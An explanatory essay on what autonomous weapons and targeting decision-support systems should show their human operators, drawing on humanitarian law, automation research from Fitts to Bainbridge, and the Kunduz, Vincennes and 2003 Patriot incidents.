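# What Autonomous Systems Should Tell Their Human Operators So That People Can Judge Under Uncertainty

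## The judgement an operator makes and the information it needs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. In both cases a person, the operator, controls or supervises the machine, or approves or rejects what it proposes. Operators often cannot see the target directly. From a video feed, a symbol on a map, or perhaps a name with a score beside it, they must reach a conclusion that the evidence supports but does not prove. How sound that conclusion is depends a good deal on the information the machine gives them.

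*Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Letendre, 2020) gives an example of such a judgement. A soldier in a counterinsurgency watches the same truck come down the same road at the same time on five consecutive days. Each time it stops, waits ten minutes and leaves, so the soldier expects it again on the sixth day. That day the driver gets out and runs, and the soldier concludes that the truck holds explosives. The soldier may be right and have time to warn others, or the truck may have been making a routine delivery all week and the driver had some other reason to leave it.

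Letendre calls all of this inductive reasoning, which is correct in the broad sense that the conclusion goes beyond the evidence and may be wrong. But it involves two different steps. The soldier expects the truck on the sixth day by extending a pattern from the previous five. The conclusion about explosives cannot come from such a pattern, because the driver has never run before. The soldier reaches it by considering what could explain why the driver is running and choosing the explanation that fits best, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation.

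The quality of the inference depends on which rival explanations the soldier thought of and how common each one is. Suppose that one truck in ten thousand on that road carries a bomb, that its driver always runs, and that the driver of a harmless truck runs one time in a thousand. Among ten thousand trucks, about eleven drivers will run, and ten of them will have left a harmless truck. The soldier would do well to look for another fact that is likely if there is a bomb and unlikely if there isn't.

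In deduction, by contrast, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If an order closes the road to all vehicles after dark, and the truck is on the road after dark, then the truck is breaking the order. Computers do this kind of reasoning quickly and well. But they can't deduce from these premises that the driver is hostile, and adding more rules about roads and hours wouldn't change that.

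Intent is the hard part to judge because no sensor records it. Letendre quotes Steven Harris and Jennifer Narkevicius, who wrote in the trade magazine *Control Engineering* that intent "can only be inferred". Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, reaches much the same conclusion by reviewing the sources that military analysts use. Imagery cannot show the precise reasons for a movement, and physical signatures, such as a missile's flight profile, cannot establish what the adversary intends. Intercepted conversations reveal more about intent, but at best they show what the speaker believes.

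A US strike on a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010 depended on an inference about who was in the vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack American and Afghan troops, and the crew of a Predator drone led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements. Observers had spotted two children near the vehicles, but the commander still came to believe that the convoy held only armed insurgents.

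The commander had time to judge, having let the situation develop for several hours, according to the military's own summary, published by its media service, DVIDS. But according to the same summary, drone personnel ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was something other than an attacking force. Without those signs, "reinforcements" was a reasonable best explanation for the convoy.

### From the sensor to the decision

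The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes a robot as running a loop in which it senses, processes the data with software, and acts. When a person has a say, a display presents information to them after the processing, and they make a decision before the robot acts.

Information can be lost at the first step because a machine registers only what its sensors can detect. Letendre imagines a robot with a single thermal camera. It can build a map of temperatures, but it has no visual images, distances or speeds, so it bases its decisions on an incomplete map. Sensor noise and imprecise movement, such as wheels turning 49 degrees when the command was 45, also introduce errors into the map. Prior knowledge, such as a topographical map, can reduce the uncertainty but rarely removes it, so anyone relying on the robot's information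 needs to know how uncertain it is.

The next loss of information comes when software or an analyst turns measurements into labels. Voss gives the example of an object in a poor image that could be a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. If the screen shows only "missile support vehicle", the operator can't see that it might be a van and has no reason to look again. Analysts also discard alternatives without any software. In what Voss calls the "best guess strategy", people habitually either accept evidence of uncertain accuracy in full or reject it, because weighing it is hard.

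Readers can misunderstand a word for probability even when the analyst has chosen it carefully. Under the standard that US intelligence agencies use, an event with a 55 per cent chance counts as "likely". A commander who takes "likely" to mean nine times in ten will think the event more probable than the analyst meant.

The attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 went wrong at several of these points. The crew of an AC-130 gunship, supporting American and Afghan ground forces, fired on a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). No autonomous weapon took part, but the crew were judging a distant building through instruments and radio messages, and most operators of remote systems are in the same position.

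*Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, by the American commander in Afghanistan (Campbell, 2015), gives the fullest short account of the strike. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency, without the list of sites that its crew must not strike. Then its electronics failed. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reported that the crew could not receive the list in flight because the satellite radio had gone down.

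The crew near Kunduz believed that someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where some targeting systems were less accurate. The ground force sent the correct coordinates of its intended target, a former intelligence headquarters that Afghan troops believed insurgents had occupied. The aircraft's fire control system placed those coordinates in an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had, and found the hospital.

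Headquarters at Bagram had one more chance to check the target, because the crew sent it the building's coordinates a minute before firing. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The firing began at 2:08 a.m. At 2:20 an officer at Bagram took a call from MSF saying that its hospital was under attack, but headquarters and the special operations commander did not realise the mistake until 2:37. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the figure to 42.

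The list never reached the aircraft, the target's position changed on board, and the hospital's warning took seventeen minutes to have any effect. The crew could see that the open field was the wrong target, but they did not act on signs that the hospital was wrong too.

### Approving, supervising and taking advice

An operator's role determines what they need to know and how early. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person approves each action, and *on the loop* when the system acts unless that person stops it. An operator in the loop who is unsure can withhold approval, and the system will not act, but an unsure operator on the loop who spends ten seconds thinking may let an attack go ahead.

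The ICRC lists three conditions for on-the-loop supervision to work. The operator must have continuous situation awareness, enough time to intervene and a means of intervening, such as a communication link. Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The ICRC doubts that these conditions are enough, because operators may trust the machine too much (automation bias) or shift moral responsibility for what happens onto it. Taking over suddenly can also be dangerous, since a pilot, for example, must keep the aircraft flying while working out what the autopilot was doing. As one safeguard, the ICRC suggests designing systems so that they always alert the operator, and leave time to respond, before starting an attack.

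Letendre expects operators to move from being in the loop to being on the loop as machines get faster, and later to oversee several loops at once. Each move leaves less time per decision and makes the operator more dependent on the machine to flag which cases need attention. The machine can flag only the kinds of uncertainty its designers built it to detect.

Systems also differ in whether they act on their output or give it to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes autonomous weapons as executing decisions that people made earlier and in general terms, such as which types of target to attack. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or where or when, and so has to judge beforehand how it will behave in the area and period in which it will operate. A decision-support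 system may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, but a person interprets the result and makes the specific decision.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between direct and indirect harm. In its example, software for finding temporary command centres mistakes a peaceful gathering for enemy activity because it lacks data on local religious or cultural practices.

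An operator is a safeguard only if they can find out that the system's output is wrong, and they may not be able to. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system that ranks targets also influences which ones the operator looks at. The operator cannot correct an omission that never appeared on the screen. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separates two uses of decision support, processing intelligence and nominating targets, because it finds distinct problems in each. This distinction seems right, since a nominated target at least looks like a proposal, while processed intelligence can look like fact.

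The hardware does not always determine which kind of system an operator has. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage the selected target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that any classification has to be based on how a system is used rather than on its hardware.

### What the law requires of the person deciding

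The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, places its duties on people. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, set out the main ones, most of which appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

- Distinction (Article 48): attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may not attack civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.
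- Proportionality (Article 51): they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions (Article 57): they must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

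Article 50 adds that when there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers generally regard the core duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as customary law that binds every party to a conflict.

Taken literally, Article 50 would protect the truck driver on almost any evidence, because an inference about intent always leaves some doubt. Voss describes the working standard as a reasonable level of certainty, and reports that experts at a meeting could not agree on an exact formula, though every version proposed contained "reasonable" or "honest". In practice, decision-makers weigh the intelligence they have, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would cause. The soldier by the road may have to act in seconds, and moving people away from the truck requires far less certainty than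 shooting the driver. An operator watching the same truck by video from another country often has time to check further.

Waiting helps only if the operator can learn more. The official commentary on the protocol, which Voss quotes, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to call for additional information even when the doubt is slight, and to check its accuracy seriously. An operator can hardly do this without some sign of doubt, so a display that shows a label without a confidence level removes the prompt to ask for more information.

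The law also judges the decision on the information reasonably available when the person made it, not on what emerged later. Some states have put this in writing. In its declaration on joining the protocol, Algeria interprets "everything feasible" in view of the information and means available at the time, according to the text in the treaty database of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

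Voss gives a case in which the principle decided the outcome, a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria that killed between four and sixty-four civilians, depending on the source. Partner forces had given assurances that no civilians were in the area, special operations troops on the ground had reported seeing none, and the drone video had shown none. A four-star general who reviewed the strike found that the ground commander, "through no fault of his own", had relied on data that was not fully accurate.

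It would be unfair to blame a person for missing information that nobody could have shown them. A system that passes on less information therefore reduces what anyone can fairly expect of its operator. If only the information on the screen counted as available, an armed force could lower the standard for its operators by building a screen that shows less.

Two duties count against such a narrow reading. Operators who have doubts must ask for more information, and commanders must set up effective arrangements for collecting and evaluating intelligence. Some of the responsibility therefore shifts to people who acted long before the attack, including those who must review weapons and design interfaces. How responsibility is divided among them is unsettled, and Boulanin and colleagues list as an open question whether one person or several are responsible for using an autonomous weapon.

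### Reliable and actionable information

Letendre says good inductive judgement requires that people receive "reliable and actionable information". Information is reliable when its users know how often such information is wrong under their current conditions and can accept that rate. It is actionable when it arrives in time and in a form that can change the operator's decision.

A machine can work reliably and still give its operator unreliable information. The ICRC makes a related point about anti-personnel landmines. A mine may be reliable in the sense that it goes off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, but it is useless for identifying soldiers because a farmer's weight sets it off too. Similarly, a guess about who is in a truck can be very poor even when the camera it relies on works perfectly.

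At Kunduz, reliable information existed that the crew could not readily access. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to several recipients in the American and NATO chains of command on 29 September, four days before the strike. *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, published by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, confirms that the coordinates were correct and were in the no-strike database. One correct entry does not show how accurate the rest of the list was, but a fixed position supplied by a building's own occupants is about as dependable as wartime information gets. The military later began loading the list onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages received in flight (CENTCOM, 2016).

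The radio description of the target was actionable but not reliable. It reached the crew in time, and they used it to choose what to fire at. But nobody knew how often a crew would find the right building by roughly matching a spoken description to a large building seen at night from miles away. The intended target stood about 400 metres from the hospital. The crew also saw no hostile activity at the building they had chosen, which should have counted against the match.

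The crew had better information later in the operation, when the aircraft returned to its normal orbit and its grid system lined up with the correct building. By then, in Campbell's account, they had fixed on the physical description and did not rely on the grid.

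## How work was divided between humans and machines, 1951 to 1983

The idea that people should do the inductive reasoning and machines the deductive comes from air traffic control. In 1950 ten psychologists began planning research for the Air Navigation Development Board, which was designing the future American control system. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). Writers on military autonomy returned to the report's division of reasoning in 2014 and 2020.

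To plan the research, the group had to guess how much of the work machines would take over. They considered four possibilities, ranging from fully automatic control to people making most of the decisions with better displays and computers to help them. They then compared people with machines in eleven respects:

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
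| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computing |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The original wording is more careful than most later versions. It compares people with "present-day machines", which in 1951 meant autopilots, automatic telephone exchanges and early computers. The authors warned that they could not foresee what people would build later, and admitted that some of their general statements were little better than informed opinion.

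The 1951 report used "inductive reasoning" to mean formulating a new principle from masses of data, as scientists do. It gave the original idea behind Einstein's theory as an example and said that nobody had managed to build a machine that could do this. Few operators need to reason this way. The soldier wondering why a truck driver is running needs something closer to what the report calls judgement, which is drawing on experiences similar but not identical to the present case. The 1951 claim about induction is therefore weaker support than it appears for the view that only a person can judge intent.

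Fitts and his colleagues were more exact about deduction. They wrote that a machine can work through all the deductions from a set of postulates and reject the invalid ones, but someone has to build the postulates in. Comparing a target's coordinates with a no-strike list is this kind of work, so by the logic of the 1951 list, a machine should have looked for the match that staff at Bagram missed. It would protect only the buildings that someone had put on the no-strike list. Fitts and his colleagues proposed a similar safeguard for air traffic, equipment that would make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

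According to the report, people are also poor at watching automatic equipment, because they become bored and inattentive when little happens. Yet a controller who has to take over in an emergency must understand the traffic at that moment and "for a short time preceding it". The report concluded that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, noted in the foreword that not everyone would agree.

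Another of its principles is that the best-informed person should decide. For example, a pilot knows about ice and remaining fuel, while a controller knows about traffic over a wide area. At Kunduz this principle would not have settled who should decide, because the crew and headquarters each had only part of the information.

### Ten levels of automation

The 1951 list assigns each ability to either humans or machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) considered the cases in between. They were working at MIT on remotely controlled underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

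Most writers now use a wording from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
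7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The 1978 version started slightly higher. At its lowest level, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the person does the whole job until the computer carries out the decision.

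An operator at level 5 is in the loop, and one at level 6 is on the loop. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer may take exactly the same action, and the levels differ only in whether it reports the action always, on request, or when it decides to. This matters most when a system acts more than once, because a person who always gets a report may see that the first action was a mistake and prevent the second. If reports come only on request, the person may not know there is a reason to ask, since only the report would have shown it. At level 9 the person can't tell whether the lack of a report means that nothing has happened.

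Suppose that software searches drone video of a road for a mobile missile launcher, and that 200 vehicles pass in a day.

At level 3 the software picks out three vehicles for the operator to study. The operator needs to know how the software chose them, because all three may be civilian lorries. The operator also needs to know how often it misses a launcher, because the real one may be among the other 197 vehicles.

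At level 5, the system proposes one vehicle as a target, and a weapon fires if the operator approves. The operator now needs the evidence about that vehicle, including the next most likely explanation for it, for example that the vehicle is a lorry carrying a crane.

At level 6 the weapon fires after thirty seconds unless the operator vetoes the attack. The operator has to receive and understand the same evidence within that time. A broken radio link prevents the attack at level 5, but at level 6 the attack goes ahead unless the weapon is designed to hold fire when it loses contact.

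At level 8 the weapon fires at whatever the software classifies as a launcher and keeps a log that the operator can check. An operator who notices smoke on the road may think to check it, but one who is busy with another screen probably won't, and the weapon may hit a second crane lorry for the same reason it hit the first.

The level of a decision doesn't show how much the machine did beforehand. In the level 5 case a person approves the attack, but software has already discarded 199 vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A decision-support system can automate the first two almost completely and still leave the choice to a person.

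*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a single scale allows only for cases where more automation means less human control, and proposes that designers aim for a high degree of both. An automatic check against the no-strike list would be an example, since it adds automation and helps the crew hit only what they mean to hit. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with another researcher that existing models of levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Sheridan's book responds to the complaint that the levels give designers no guidance by pointing out that they were never intended to do so in the 1978 report.

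People still use the scale to classify systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to software that helps people explore data, and found only five of the ten levels in use. For a weapon, the level matters mainly because it determines when the machine communicates with the operator.

### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) of University College London asked what happens to the people who remain after engineers have automated most of a job. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, with some from aircraft. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over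 or call for help when it isn't.

Taking over generally requires more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong. But an operator who only watches gets no practice. Experienced plant operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, whereas beginners make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

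Operators who only watch also lose their running knowledge of the process, which Bainbridge called working storage. It includes recent readings, but also the predictions and decisions that an operator has already made and expects to need. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has only "minimum information" to go on.

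Some reactions are much quicker. The 1951 report cites an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took about a second and a half to begin. Deciding whether a vehicle is hostile is more like diagnosing a plant than levelling an aircraft, because the answer depends on what has been happening.

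Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

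When a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, nobody can check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whether the operator's judgement or the computer's decision should prevail. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. She concluded that if people must check the details, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a pace that they can follow, even if others would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to find where the disagreement starts.

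Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes and to make their own failures obvious.

An operator taking over a weapon therefore needs to know what the system saw earlier as well as what it sees now. For example, the system watching the road might hand over a vehicle labelled "launcher, 70 per cent". The operator would judge better knowing that the software had called it a civilian lorry for the previous fifty minutes, and that the label changed when the vehicle went behind some trees and the image got worse. The new label would then look more like a sensor problem than a discovery. The software had this information at some point, so the designers need only make it keep the history and show it.

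The operator also needs to know what the machine is still doing, such as preparing to fire, and how much time is left. Bainbridge made a similar point about computers that share an operator's work. If people don't know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, they have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

Even a good history takes time to read. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle a failure that develops within seconds. If engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Where shutting down was simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. The nearest equivalent for a weapon is holding fire. This gives the operator time to catch up and may do little harm when the target is a parked vehicle, but a ship's crew may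 not be able to wait when a missile is approaching.

Her paper is an argument supported by other people's studies. The figure of a quarter to half an hour comes from industrial plants and may not hold for weapons. Engineers could measure how long operators of a given system take to understand a situation they have not been following, and compare that with the time the system allows.

### The list's critics and defenders

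Bainbridge thought it was no longer enough to assign people and machines the tasks each does best, because this ignores how the two work together and how operators keep their skills and motivation. A university class exercise, *Allocation of Tasks to Humans and Machines* (2018), illustrates the difficulty. Students had to say whether a human or a machine was better suited to locking a surface-to-air missile on to a potential target, keeping it aimed, and deciding whether to fire. Even if a machine is better at the first two tasks and a person at the third, the person may know the target largely through the machine's tracking. If the tracker has drifted on to another aircraft, the person will be judging the wrong target, however carefully they decide.

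The other common criticism is that the list dates quickly. Sheridan's book calls it "obviously out of date" because modern sensors and computers outperform people in several of its categories. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defended the Fitts list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which tasks engineers automate, and argue that it captures the main regularity, which is that engineers automate a task when a machine does it better. In their view, a simple theory has to leave things out, and theories that stress cooperation between people and machines give no guidance on whether to automate a particular task. They also point out that Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951 about lost skills and about people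 having to take over in an emergency, decades before these became standard criticisms of automation.

The last point is fair, and the full report is less naive than its reputation suggests. The rest of the defence is less convincing. The 1951 group wanted principles for deciding what people and machines should do, and de Winter and Dodou themselves cite a review that found the list was still the most widely used technique for making such decisions. A theory that correctly predicts what engineers will automate may still be a poor guide to what they should automate. It also doesn't indicate what the machine should then tell the person.

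In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) surveyed 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 crowdsourced respondents from 103 countries to find out whether people still agreed with the list. For each of its eleven statements, respondents said whether humans surpassed machines or machines surpassed humans. They considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which the 1951 list had assigned to humans. Inductive reasoning and judgement are not among the reversals named in the paper's abstract.

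The survey measured opinion, so it does not show what machines could do in 2015, let alone what they can do now that machine learning has advanced. De Winter and Hancock also found that the 1951 report had already addressed some of the apparent disagreements. For example, it noted that engineers could build instruments to detect wavelengths that people cannot see or hear.

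## What crews were shown in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, 1988 to 2003

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis tapes recorded the aircraft's position, height and speed second by second, along with many of the buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare what the system had recorded with what the crew believed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments from the senior officers who reviewed them.

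### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airfield, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. Then one of the ship's guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship at 30 knots to keep another gun pointed at the boats. The turn was so hard that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where Captain Will Rogers was in command.

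The times below are in UTC and the distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Rogers's air-warfare adviser reports an F-14 to the task force commander; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge it |
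| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers decides not to fire when the aircraft reaches 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Rogers hears correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, then reports of a descent |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05 |

The ship fired two missiles at 06:54:22, and the first hit the airliner 21 seconds later, at 13,500 feet. The airliner had been climbing throughout its flight and had stayed within its assigned airway.

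### Where the fighter and the descent came from

Military aircraft can answer a radio query with a Mode II code. The Airbus had no equipment for sending one and answered only in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The identification supervisor read the replies on a separate instrument that picked up signals from a chosen distance. He set it on the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move it for almost 90 seconds, so it was still collecting replies from around the airfield when the airliner was well on its way to the ship. Fogarty's explanation is that a military aircraft on the ground there sent the Mode II reply the instrument picked up, and that atmospheric conditions carried its signal unusually far. Iranian F-14s had used the same code before.

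The supervisor announced the possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another operator added "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens. Aegis never matched a Mode II reply to this aircraft. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer following the track, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but remained convinced that it was a fighter. Nobody reading the label on the screen could tell that it rested on a single reply from a different instrument.

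The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. An operator had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small console screen to see it, then remember the previous number to know whether the aircraft was climbing. The coordinator's console would have shown a steady climb while he was reporting a descent.

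Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only distances, which listeners took for altitudes, or that he swapped the two figures. The closeness of the numbers makes these explanations more plausible. At 12 miles the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet, and from there the distance kept falling while the altitude rose. The coordinator later remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but Aegis recorded it at 12,950 feet.

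A swap does not explain everything, since several others remembered about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one such memory to the wreckage, which passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile struck. The crew may also have confused two track numbers. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another American ship, USS Sides. Three minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes briefly called up that track. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor remembered the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it was about 380. Fogarty found no mix-up in the data link between the ships. A person could still have read the wrong track, but one matching speed is weak evidence for that.

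The mistaken version spread quickly. The ship's message that day described an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the aircraft had been diving and outside its airway. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on both points.

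### What Rogers could have used

Rogers gave many reasons for firing, and several were true. The aircraft was heading for his ship, it had come from an airfield that fighters used, and it had not answered repeated warnings. But an airliner could easily have behaved the same way. The pilot was busy talking to air traffic controllers and, Fogarty thought, probably not monitoring the emergency frequency. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The crew also aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but they could not expect an airliner to react, because airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such radar.

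The reviewers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have changed the decision. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He is right that a climb does not rule out an attack, but Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar, so he was giving weight to evidence against an attack. The false report was worse than no report, because the aircraft's climb pointed to an airliner and the reported descent pointed to a fighter. By 10 miles, however, Rogers was also running out of room to fire, and nobody can now separate the effect of the reported altitude from that of the distance.

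Crowe thought the F-14 label made little difference too, because without it the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile". The "assumed hostile" label deserved less weight than it got, because the task force's instructions had crews apply it to every track that began in Iran, so it described only where the aircraft had come from. Crist ordered a correction to the instructions. The rules of engagement also required positive identification before firing, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. The task force commander, who agreed to Rogers's plan and could not check the data himself, counted the F-14 identification among his reasons. A report of "One Mode II reply, not repeated, not matched to this track" would have given Rogers and the commander something to question.

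The display of the airway was also misleading. Rogers took the aircraft's distance from the centre of the airway as evidence that it was not an airliner, since airliners usually flew down the centre. The airway was 20 miles wide and the aircraft was inside it, 3.4 miles from the centre, but the large screen in front of his air-warfare adviser showed the airway as a single line.

The crew also needed to know roughly how common each kind of aircraft was among those leaving the airfield (the base rate). Airlines had scheduled ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day. F-14s had flown about one patrol a day over the previous eight days, and other fighters also flew from there. This favours an airliner, though less strongly during a gunfight, since Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during fighting in April. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule when the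 aircraft appeared, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, so the schedule could not show whether the aircraft was an airliner.

The pilot's radio calls might have helped the Vincennes crew identify the plane as an airliner. At about 06:54 he made a routine position report to the controllers at Bandar Abbas. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civilian frequencies, which was kept on the emergency channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour. Adding a second radio and someone to listen to it would have been a modest change for a cruiser.

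The Sides, 18 miles away, could also have helped. Members of its crew recognised the aircraft as a civilian flight, and its captain judged it no threat. Nothing in the inquiry's timeline indicates that Rogers heard either opinion.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a land-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Shortly before midnight UTC on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

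The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They queried it electronically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, in line with their rules of engagement.

The computer showed the wrong symbol because its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began descending towards the airfield. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A crew who saw only the symbol could not know that an aircraft coming in to land might produce it.

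The missing reply seemed to confirm the classification. Both systems relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded query. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's transponder before the flight, but the board concluded that it had developed a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to use the procedures for flying with a failed transponder. The Patriot crew could not tell from the missing reply alone whether they were tracking a missile or an aircraft with a broken transponder.

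The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, but the crew should have known they had one fewer check than usual.

They were also cut off from most other sources of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a transponder signal.

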